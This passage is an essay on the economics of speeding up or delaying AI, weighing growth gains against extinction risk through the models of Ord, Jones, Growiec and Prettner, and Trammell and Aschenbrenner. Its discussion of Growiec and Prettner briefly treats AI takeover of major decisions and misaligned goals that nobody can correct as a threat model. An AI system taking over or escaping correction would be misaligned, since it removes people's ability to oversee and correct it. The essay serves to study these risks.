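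The same formula applies to AI. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, and that if it doesn't, humanity lasts until a fixed date. With the values in the table, bringing everything forward by a year gains 90 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1, for an expected gain of 80. So if waiting does nothing to make AI safer, it is better not to wait. But if the good future lasts a million years, each with a value of 100, its total value is 100 million. A delay that loses 80 is then worthwhile even if it lowers the 10% risk by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Ord's chapter uses a different method and gets a result of the same scale. For a species with a million years ahead of it, he finds that a year's advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future, and he thinks the improvement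 in survival is much easier to achieve.

In terms of the formulas, Bostrom's 2003 argument is a case with a fixed end date. As Ord notes in the chapter, Bostrom's civilisation reaches its full size sooner, while the stars wind down at their usual time. However, if civilisation declines gradually before it ends, being ahead of schedule during the decline is a disadvantage, so the ideal head start would last until humanity's peak and then disappear.

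### Why economists' models hide the loss

Many growth models have no final year. If the table went on forever, the advanced history would be better at every date, because there would always be another year to bring forward. The 10 that humanity skipped would never show up as a loss, because the series has no end. Ord says this reminds him of a Ponzi scheme, since each generation borrows benefits from the next and there is no last generation to bear the loss.

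Discounting hides the loss even in a history that does end. At a rate of 10% a year, with the first year counted in full, the original history in the table is worth about 175, and the history that is a year ahead but ends a year sooner is worth about 182. Acceleration therefore looks beneficial, although it has removed 10 units of welfare and added none. This happens because the improvements come early and are discounted little, while the missing year comes last and is discounted heavily. A 10% rate exaggerates the effect in such a short history, but a far lower rate would also hide the loss over several centuries.

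Ord concedes that an economist could defend speed by arguing that we prefer good things early, even if there are fewer of them in total. Cowen can't use this defence, because he begins his case for growth by rejecting that preference.

Some economists have a better reason to discount distant benefits, which is that humanity might not survive to enjoy them. But if they use the same yearly risk of extinction whatever happens to technology, they are assuming that the total risk depends on how many years pass and not on how far technology advances. That assumes an answer to Ord's question that favours speed.

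### AI is only one part of progress

Ord's argument concerns a world that is a year ahead in everything. He guesses that such an advance might take the equivalent of everyone alive working for a year. People who want to accelerate AI want only that one technology to arrive sooner, while courts, treaties and research on controlling AI may stay roughly where they were.

This makes the moving end date more worrying for AI than for progress in general. If the danger comes from AI that people don't yet know how to control, developing it sooner without that knowledge may make a catastrophe more likely as well as earlier. Ord's chapter cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's view that humanity endangers itself when its technology advances faster than its wisdom. Delaying only AI would give other kinds of progress time to catch up, which delaying everything equally could not do.

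But delaying only AI also has a disadvantage that a uniform delay lacks, because other dangers still arrive on schedule. If engineered viruses would cause a catastrophe in 2060 regardless, delaying AI by a year means one year less of whatever AI would have provided before then, including help against the viruses. Delaying AI doesn't move that end date, even though people caused the catastrophe. Whether an ending counts as fixed or moving therefore depends on which technology someone proposes to speed up.

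A lasting increase in the speed of progress would change the calculation again. The chapter considers a society that, for as long as it survives, achieves in every 100 years what would have taken 101. If its end comes forward in proportion, it passes through the same stages but spends about 1% less time in each, so it loses about 1% of its entire future instead of a single year. Ord doubts that such cases are common. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably did little more than bring the change forward. If someone will build transformative AI sooner or later, a year's delay likewise shifts its date, so the simpler formula applies even though AI could raise growth for decades.

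Ord describes himself as an optimist and an advocate for progress, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing that progress is bad. Nor does he argue that humanity should stand still. Delaying progress by a year is different from stagnating permanently. In the table, five years stuck at 10 would total only 50, against 230 for the history that progresses, though standing still would come out ahead if it kept humanity alive for more than 23 years. Ord rejects the step from "progress has made life better" to "more speed would be good". The history of living standards can support the first claim without showing when humanity will go extinct.

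### Replies

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a Substack essay, accepts Ord's framework but still favours faster progress. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself probably does so early, before spreading across many planets, and governs itself badly, while one that lasts until the stars burn out is likely to be larger and wiser. The essay infers that most of the value lies in worlds with a fixed end date, so we should act as if we live in one.

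This is a good reply, but the total value of a world is the wrong thing to compare. By Ord's formula, a year's head start adds one final year, however many years came before it. The essay's argument works because a civilisation spread over many planets would have very good final years, and how long it lasts makes no difference. Such a future also makes survival more important, because extinction would lose all of its years, while a year's delay would lose only one.

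The essay itself raises some counterarguments. Self-destruction might be 15 times as likely as a fixed end date, in which case the formula favors speeding up only if the final year would be more than 16 times as good as the present one. Faster progress may also be less reflective and sloppier, which would raise the odds of self-destruction as well as change its date. And it is hard to speed up only the safe technologies, because discoveries spread. Early nuclear physicists, for example, could not easily have told where their research would lead.

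Another reply is that progress makes the future longer. Better technology could deflect an asteroid, and Ord notes in his work on the universe that a civilisation spread over many stars would survive disasters that a single planet would not. Ord says he would be delighted if this reply were true, but he thinks natural dangers are so small that progress can do little by removing them. From the fossil record, he estimates that their combined risk of extinction is below one in 1,000 per century, whereas progress itself seems to have introduced larger dangers. The reply is stronger if progress also protects us from man-made dangers, and in some economic models faster progress can lower total risk. But Ord points out that this would be a new argument for progress, based on how long people survive rather than how well they live.

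He has a similar answer to the claim that societies need steady growth to stay stable. Perhaps they do, but that would favour raising growth from 2% to something like 3% or 5%, not to the much higher rates that enthusiasts expect from AI.

Ord's result has an exception that could appeal to people who care about animals, though few advocates of progress would want to rely on it. If the world today contains more suffering than happiness, perhaps because of factory farming, then v₀ is negative, and skipping a year is an improvement even if the end also comes earlier.

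A decade before Ord, Christiano raised a more modest doubt about progress. In *How useful is "Progress"?*, Christiano (2013) argues that general progress changes how quickly we reach a destination but not the destination itself, so it doesn't make the world much better unless we are in a rush. *On progress and prosperity* (Christiano 2014) responds to the common argument that more progress should be very valuable because past progress brought large gains. Christiano disagrees because he thinks the quality of life will probably level off eventually. Someone living 10,000 years from now would then be about equally well off whether the plateau began a year earlier or later.

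Ord and Christiano agree that general speed matters little to the distant future, but they make separate claims. A plateau limits the value of being early, but being early is harmful only if the end date moves too. In *The value of prosperity*, Christiano (2013) comes closer to Ord's distinction. He considers what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1% and concludes that the main benefit would be to speed up the things people are paying for. This helps against an event whose timing doesn't depend on what people do, because they will have done more by the time it arrives, but not against a by-product of their activity, which would arrive earlier.

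A year's delay matters to people alive now, most of all to those who would die during it. For everyone else, Christiano's argument is convincing about a general rise in income, which changes the date of almost everything at once, but less convincing about AI. The year in which AI arrives may determine which companies and governments build it and how much they understand about controlling it, and those things could change how the long-run future turns out.

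## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Bostrom and Ord can compare a year of progress with the survival of humanity without knowing how much people gain from getting richer, but anyone who wants to accelerate AI for the sake of growth has to say how much better life would be if AI made everyone fifty times as rich, and what chance of extinction that would be worth. Jones (2023) works out an answer in *The A.I. Dilemma*, using two models simple enough to check by hand. The paper was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

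### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler model, a society has an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate of g a year while it runs. Each year it runs, there is a probability δ that everyone dies. The society decides in advance how many years, T, to run it. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger happen at once, and that survivors then stay at their new consumption level forever. Expected welfare is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT) is the survivors' consumption, u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year at that consumption, and being dead counts as zero.

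Running the AI for slightly longer costs δ times the value of a year of life, and it brings in g times a year's consumption. The society should therefore keep going until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate values the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person has left. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so v starts at roughly 6.

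Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. The AI is then worth running until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If today's consumption is 1 and utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), then v = 6 + ln c, so v reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the chance that everyone dies in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, the formula is v = 7c − 1, and a 57% rise in consumption is enough.

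| γ | Consumption rises by a factor of | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Even with logarithmic utility, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for 40 years of faster growth is only slightly better than doing nothing. Survivors' yearly welfare rises from 6 to 10 in the model's units. With a 67% chance of survival, expected welfare is 6.7, a gain of 12%.

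If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The same is true for any δ above 1.67% a year. Jones says he made up both values of δ to illustrate the tradeoff, and nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of two. With logarithmic utility, an error of that size is enough to change the society's best choice from running the AI for 40 years to never switching it on.

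People with different incomes will also disagree about such bets. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much. Even at δ = 2%, the poorer person would want to run the AI for a little over five years, accepting a 10% risk of extinction, while the average American would not want to run it at all. Most people are poorer than Americans, so a starting value of 6 probably makes the model more cautious than a world average would. But the rich would share the extinction risk even if only poorer people wanted to take it.

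Another simplification, that consumption grows only while the AI is running, makes AI look better than it should. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* allows for 2% growth without AI, which shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 when γ is just above 1. It also considers pauses.

### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth from the start. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does. If it adopts, everyone dies at once with probability δ, and otherwise growth is faster from then on. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still better than never having it:

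δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Here U is the welfare of everyone who ever lives, discounted and added up. It depends on an effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m, where ρ is the discount rate, b the birth rate and m the death rate. Births lower r because they put more people in the future, and deaths raise it. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, which makes r 2%. With γ = 2, the total for each person now alive is

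U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The term 7/r is what the future would be worth if everyone always had unlimited consumption, and 1/(r + g) is how much less it is worth because consumption is limited. Without AI, growth is 2% and U is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, U is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI made consumption infinite on the first day (Jones's version of a singularity), U would be the full 350 and the cutoff would be 7.1%.

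| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, and the average American is already at 6. Someone ten times as rich is at 6.9. No amount of wealth from AI could therefore raise the average American's yearly welfare by more than a sixth. Ordinary growth would also provide much of that gain eventually. At 2% a year, consumption doubles in 35 years, which takes people halfway from 6 to the ceiling. The remaining gain is one-seventh of the ceiling, and at Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth would provide half the value of that gain, so the cutoff is half of one-seventh, or 7.1%.

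Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". This is roughly right if γ = 2, because 10% growth removes two-thirds of the shortfall, but wrong if γ is near 1, because the extinction risk cutoff is then more than twice as high for infinite consumption as for 10% growth.

With γ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1, in line with a large economics literature. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) report that most estimates from individuals' behaviour are above 1 and settle on 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for 10% growth and 17% for infinite consumption. However, the estimates of γ come from people with ordinary incomes making ordinary choices. Nobody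 has observed how much someone enjoys becoming 55 times as rich as today's average American, and Growiec and Prettner describe applying such estimates to extinction risk as uncharted territory.

### What less discounting does

Cowen begins his case for growth by rejecting heavy discounting, so a longtermist will want an r below 2%. With γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption is (1/7) × r/(r + 0.02), which approaches zero as r does. At an r of 0.1%, the cutoff is below 0.7%.

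The cutoff falls because AI's contribution is temporary. If nobody discounts the future, the whole shortfall under 2% growth adds up to 50 units, or about seven years at the ceiling. For a population of constant size, infinite consumption today is therefore worth about seven years at the ceiling, however long humanity lasts, while extinction loses all future value. The cutoff is about 1% if civilisation has 700 years left, as Cowen guessed, and 0.0007% if it has a million.

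Logarithmic utility reverses this result for 10% growth. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of welfare, so a society on the faster path gets further ahead every year. The cutoff rises from 36% when r is 2% to 50% when r is 1% and 75% when r is 0.1%. The growth case is strongest here, because caring more about the future justifies taking more risk for growth.

But this requires 10% growth to continue forever. After 700 years people would be more than 10³⁰ times as rich as today, and it is hard to imagine what they could spend it on. Suppose instead that consumption can't rise more than a millionfold. Ordinary growth would reach that limit in about 690 years and AI-driven growth in about 140. Without discounting, the benefit of getting there sooner is worth about as much as 190 extra years at the limit. That would justify a 30% risk of extinction if civilisation would otherwise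 last 700 years, but only a 0.02% risk if it would last a million. So even with logarithmic utility, faster growth would justify a large risk of extinction only if the future would be short anyway.

The acceptable risk also depends on whether growth would continue without AI. If growth would stop, the gap between today's welfare and the ceiling would never close, and the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would be one-seventh, or 14.3%, at any discount rate. Growiec and Prettner mention that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research may slow growth without AI, so this possibility deserves some weight. It increases the loss from renouncing AI forever much more than the loss from a short delay, after which the growth would still come.

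### Longer lives or more people?

AI that can speed growth to 10% would probably improve medicine too. When Jones halves the death rate in his model, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the extinction-risk cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29.0%. He explains that longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units, since both concern how many people are alive, and that extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

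Less discounting then seems to reverse the usual longtermist conclusion. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for infinite consumption at his usual value of ρ − b and at a much lower one.

| γ | ρ − b = 1% | ρ − b = 1%, death rate halved | ρ − b = −0.45% | ρ − b = −0.45%, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

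With γ = 2, a planner who puts more weight on the future would accept only a 3.1% extinction risk for infinite consumption alone, but a 91.2% risk if AI also halves the death rate. In the model, a lower death rate reduces the effective discount rate, r. AI then lowers r from 0.55% to 0.05% and raises the value of the future from about 1,230 to 14,000 (7/0.0005).

Most of that gain goes to extra people. Jones assumes a constant birth rate, so lower mortality permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. After a century, the population is 65% larger than it would have been, and after a thousand years it is nearly 150 times as large.

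Other assumptions about births give very different answers. In one of Jones's examples, the number of babies born each year stays constant. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population once, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. If the birth rate instead falls as much as the death rate, the population is unaffected, so r is the same with AI as without it. For γ = 2, the cutoffs then return to 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for infinite consumption. Longer lives don't raise these cutoffs because the planner places no extra value on one person living 200 years rather than two people living 100 years each.

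The 91% result also depends on population being able to grow forever. A population of eight billion growing at 0.5% a year would pass 10²³, Bostrom's figure for the whole Virgo Supercluster, in about 6,000 years, long before any ship could cross the supercluster. If population eventually reaches the same limit with or without AI, a lower death rate only gets it there sooner, so the benefit is again temporary.

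The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, lets AI change population growth directly. If AI raises growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable extinction risk is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's original model. The acceptable risk falls to 36% if the planner values the logarithm of population, and to 8% under a function in which the value of additional people declines even faster. The post also warns that a society that repeatedly took such risks would ruin itself. If it accepted a 29% risk five times, it would have an 18% chance of surviving.

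Jones points out another questionable assumption in his model. The planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as being as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. The two are also equally bad for future generations in the model, since a population that loses a tenth of its people stays a tenth smaller forever. A real population could recover, and if it did so steadily over a century, the total loss would be equivalent to about five years of life for the whole population. A 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of a tenth of the whole future, which is 70 years even if civilisation would otherwise last only 700.

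Growiec and Prettner also argue that people may accept risks to their own lives that humanity shouldn't accept for itself, because having children protects a family line against one person's death but not against everyone's.

The argument from longer lives is much stronger for people who are alive now, because their extra years don't depend on any assumption about births. Suppose someone counts only their own future, doesn't discount it, and expects the death rate to fall from 1% to 0.5%. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, that person should accept a 52% extinction risk. So Jones's most permissive results fit a person-affecting view better than the longtermism he applies them to.

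### A much lower estimate

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question as Jones and arrive at a far lower number. According to Growiec's publication list, their paper appeared in the journal Economic Modelling in 2026. They study AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people, and they argue that growth can explode only if such AI also takes over the major decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They then divide the danger into steps:

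p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals conflict with human survival from the start, and p₄ that its goals begin well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If each probability is 50%, the total risk is about 19%.

In the paper's main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%, the discount rate is 3%, and γ is 1.5. Faster growth would then justify an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and later discussion support 0.28%.) This cutoff falls to about one in 87,000 with γ = 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

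Their results differ from Jones's mostly because they value a year of life much more highly. Their utility function reaches zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, instead of Jones's 6. At his figure of $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, nearly 70 times the usual American estimate. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption in their main case, the cutoff would be 16%.

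Growiec and Prettner's very high value of life comes from where they set the minimum, and it changes greatly with γ. With γ = 2, a year of life becomes worth 47,000 years of consumption. They could reasonably defend a very high value by arguing that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, but that is not how they arrive at theirs. Their figure of 0.28% is therefore weak evidence about how much risk people should accept, though it shows how sensitive these models are to an assumption that is easy to overlook.

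They also write that a more patient planner would tolerate more risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this for logarithmic utility but not for γ = 2. At 30% growth, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 0.00115% with a 3% discount rate to 0.0002% with a 0.2% rate. Jones's result for a singularity without longer lives goes in the same direction.

Unlike Jones's model, theirs can also include dangers that arrive late. In the main case, the planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is equivalent to the 0.28% cutoff for immediate extinction because, at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the total value of the future. At a rate of 0.2%, extinction would have to be more than 3,500 years away, and without discounting, no date would be late enough.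 Someone who shares Cowen's view of discounting has no reason to accept certain extinction after 196 years in exchange for AI.

The planner accepts even less risk if the yearly hazard rate rises with consumption. If the rate rises towards a fixed limit, the planner adopts AI only when that limit is at most about one in 11,000. If it keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner essentially never adopts AI in the main case.

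Growiec and Prettner compare these cutoffs with published guesses about the risk, taken from a list by the campaign group PauseAI. The guesses range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through 0.38% (superforecasters) and 10% to 20% (Elon Musk) to above 95% (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky). Under Jones's 4.9% cutoff, adopting AI would be justified at the superforecasters' figure but not at Musk's. Under a 0.28% cutoff it would be justified at neither, and under logarithmic utility it would be justified at both. The guesses include the chance that dangerous AI never arrives, so the risk from adopting it would be higher than the listed figures.

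### The price of one year

All these cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Few people who want a delay propose to give up AI forever, so it is more useful to ask how much a short wait would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. With a small change, we can use Jones's richer model to calculate this. Suppose society waits a year while income grows at 2%, then adopts AI and grows at 10%. Suppose too that AI's risk is small to begin with and, for now, that AI has no effect on mortality.

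With γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 1%, waiting a year to adopt AI breaks even if it reduces extinction risk by 0.10 percentage points. Adopting at once is worth 690.9 and waiting a year is worth 690.2, a loss of about 0.72. At the end of that year, the remaining future is worth 684 in the same units, so each percentage point of extinction risk removed by then is worth 6.84. Dividing 0.72 by 6.84 gives the break-even reduction. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, with the cutoffs for comparison.

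| Effective discount rate | Risk cutoff, γ = 1 | Risk cutoff, γ = 2 | Break-even for a one-year delay, γ = 1 | Break-even for a one-year delay, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 0.73 points | 0.20 points |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.50 points | 0.10 points |
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.075 points | 0.011 points |

With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 1%, the break-even is 0.17 points.

A high cutoff for acceptable extinction risk does not justify hurrying. A planner with logarithmic utility and a 0.1% discount rate would accept a 75% chance of extinction rather than never have AI, but would still delay AI by a year to reduce the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A year's delay loses only a small part of the benefits that the planner would lose by never having AI.

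The bottom row can also describe someone who doesn't discount welfare. Growiec and Prettner note that a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a discount rate. If births equal deaths, an effective rate of 0.1% therefore fits a person who counts all generations equally and expects civilisation to last about a thousand years. Cowen's 700 years would give similar numbers.

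With γ = 2, the break-even extinction risk keeps shrinking as the future gets longer. Without any discounting, a year's delay loses about as much value as six weeks at the ceiling. If all progress stopped for a year, the loss under Ord's formula for a fixed end date would be v₁ − v₀, or 7 − 6 = 1 unit. Here ordinary growth continues during the delay, so the loss is about 0.8 units.

These break-evens are lower than the 1.5 percentage points from the earlier dollar calculation for the same delay, because that calculation treated a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth only 1/121 as much to someone 11 times as rich, and people that rich would bear much of the loss.

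Waiting looks even better if AI is very dangerous. If the initial risk is 10% and the discount rate is 1%, the break-even falls from 0.50 to 0.41 points with logarithmic utility, and from 0.10 to 0.007 points with γ = 2. Everyone gets another safe year before facing the gamble, and at high risk that year is worth nearly as much as the growth it postpones. (With γ = 2, a 10% risk is above the cutoff, so the planner would prefer never to adopt AI. The break-even matters only if someone will adopt it anyway.)

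Waiting does more harm if AI would improve medicine. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even at Jones's discount rate of 2% rises from 0.73 to 1.1 points with logarithmic utility, and from 0.20 to 0.66 points with γ = 2. With Jones's fixed birth rate, a year's delay also leaves every later generation about 0.5% smaller, so the break-even never falls much below half a percentage point, however little the planner discounts the future. If births fall in step with deaths, the figures in the table apply again, though the people who died during the wait would still have lost decades of life.

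Growiec and Prettner calculate that even with logarithmic utility, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, that sacrifice would set consumption back only about seven years. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, studies spending on safety directly, but the planner could also gain safety by delaying AI. A delay of about eight years that removed the whole 10% risk would leave the planner as well off as adopting AI at once.

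## Can faster growth make extinction less likely?

The break-evens above treat a year without AI as safe. But nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens already carry some chance of catastrophe every year. If faster progress would end that danger sooner, it might lower the total risk of extinction, and a longtermist could favour speed for the sake of survival alone. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the strongest case for this view. Philip Trammell was an economist at Oxford when the paper came out, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is the essayist whose growth forecast Moll and Imas quote.

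### Time spent in danger

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Two hostile countries that keep missiles ready to launch face a state risk, because each year brings new chances of a false alarm. Transition risk comes from taking a step, such as launching a new technology, no matter how long the world waits to take it. A laboratory that creates a new virus takes a transition risk, which would be the same a year later if nothing else changed.

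Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world that has only state risk. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology and nothing else, and technology passes through each level once on its way up. Total risk is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is how fast technology is advancing at that level. The chance that humanity never destroys itself is e^(−X). Because Ȧ is in the denominator, advancing faster through any level lowers X.

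Suppose there are only three levels, with the made-up hazard rates in the table.

| | Yearly hazard | Years at the original speed | Years if level 1 goes faster | Years if levels 1 and 2 go faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Level 2 | 0.5% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Level 3 | 0% | forever | forever | forever |
| Total risk, X | | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Chance of catastrophe | | 22% | 20% | 12% |

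Going faster through level 1 alone leaves humanity slightly safer in the long run, because it spends 25 fewer years at level 1 and no more time at level 2 than it would have anyway. But the more dangerous level 2 also arrives 25 years earlier, so the chance that a catastrophe has happened by year 50 is 14%, compared with 5% at the original speed. In slides for an economics conference, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude, contrary to the usual positions, that in this model someone who cares mainly about the next few decades may have a reason to slow technology down, but someone who cares about humanity's long-term survival does not.

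If the hazard rate at level 3 stayed at 0.1% forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain at any speed of growth. A temporary acceleration would not change that, though it could bring the date forward, which is the loss Ord describes. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% divided by the technology level. If the level rises by one each year, the cumulative hazard X grows without limit and nobody survives in the end. If the level rises with the square of time, X stays finite and survival is possible.

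Stopping at level 1 forever also makes catastrophe certain, after 1,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. Their result is a much weaker argument against a temporary halt. Five extra years at level 1 would add only 0.005 to X, raising the chance of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points.

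### Safety as a luxury

So far the argument assumes that a safe level of technology exists and that humanity will reach it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this may seem naive if technology has made the world more dangerous up to now. They are hopeful because people buy more safety as they get richer, since extra consumption becomes less valuable to them but survival doesn't.

Some evidence supports this. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) reports that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. He notes that this evidence is correlational. It also concerns ordinary dangers such as illness and pollution, where the people who pay for safety usually benefit from it themselves.

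In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society could consume A but chooses to consume only a fraction x of it. It gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a dangerous production method or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how quickly danger grows with technology if people give up nothing, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. The model requires β to be greater than α. This means that if people held their consumption constant and put all the gains from progress into safety, the hazard rate would fall.

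A planner then chooses x at each date to maximise discounted welfare. While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard rate rises by αg a year, where g is the growth rate of technology. Beyond a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard rate falls, eventually by g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after economists' similar curves for inequality and pollution. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, people value extra consumption too much to give up enough of it, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

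Their simulation begins in 1949, when the superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war. They set γ at 1.5 and both growth and the discount rate at 2%. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, to match a figure in the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today on is about 65%. Most of the remaining risk comes after the peak because the hazard rate falls slowly. With α = 1 and β = 2, its long-run decline is only 0.4% a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve.

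If all technology suddenly moved ten years ahead, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points per year of progress. To a longtermist, that is a large benefit, worth far more than the income gained, but a modest increase in some other risk could cancel it.

Policy also strengthens the case for speed because people who expect faster growth have a more valuable future to lose, and so have a reason to spend more on safety now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare growth with patience. Once a society is rich enough, raising its technology level by 1% improves its chance of survival by an amount comparable to lowering its discount rate by 1% (from 2% to 1.98%, say). Philosophers who argue for caring more about the future and economists who argue for growth may therefore both be helping to prevent extinction.

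### Does the danger ever pass?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that today's dangers are temporary. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he thinks the best argument that they are temporary is the model in the original 2020 paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. But in that model consumption causes the danger, whereas the worst risks probably come from new technology. A society that consumed less might be no safer from an engineered virus.

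Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model escapes this criticism, and technology does raise the hazard rate directly in it. But this answers the criticism only partly, because β must still be greater than α. If technology's dangers grow faster than people can buy protection against them, the only way to avoid catastrophe is to let consumption fall to nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count as the destruction of civilisation. Aschenbrenner warned in his earlier version that averting catastrophe might be impossible if a larger economy is much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish rapidly. Nobody knows whether a world in which thousands of people could each make a plague could be made safe, however much it spent.

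Thorstad's doubt weakens both the case for caution about AI and the case for speed. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year forever, civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average. Preventing a catastrophe today would then save about 1,000 years rather than the billion in Bostrom's argument, so caution would matter less. But faster growth couldn't save humanity either. It could only make people richer while they lasted, which is close to Cowen's own picture of the future. Anyone who expects humanity to have a very long future already believes that the danger will pass, and if it does, faster growth could help.

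### When speed makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result covers only balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which danger rises in proportion to the level of technology, A, while laws and safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard rate is proportional to A/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^k, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only when k is less than 1.

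With a starting hazard rate of 1% a year and k = 0.5, X is 0.02 and the chance of surviving forever is 98%. With k = 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but so slowly that the chance of catastrophe reaches 17% within a century and 86% within 10,000 years, and eventually approaches 100%. Speeding up technology has therefore raised the long-run chance of catastrophe from 2% to 100%.

According to an appendix to the paper, the same problem arises if a government subsidy speeds up a risky technology but not the technologies that would make it safe. The theorem then doesn't apply, and total risk may rise.

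Faster growth also does not reduce transition risk, the risk that comes from developing each new technology. Suppose technological progress involves ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 9.6% whether humanity does them in five years or in fifty, and the only way to reduce it is to skip some of the experiments or make them safer. Jones assumes this kind of risk in an earlier model, from 2016, which he calls Russian roulette.

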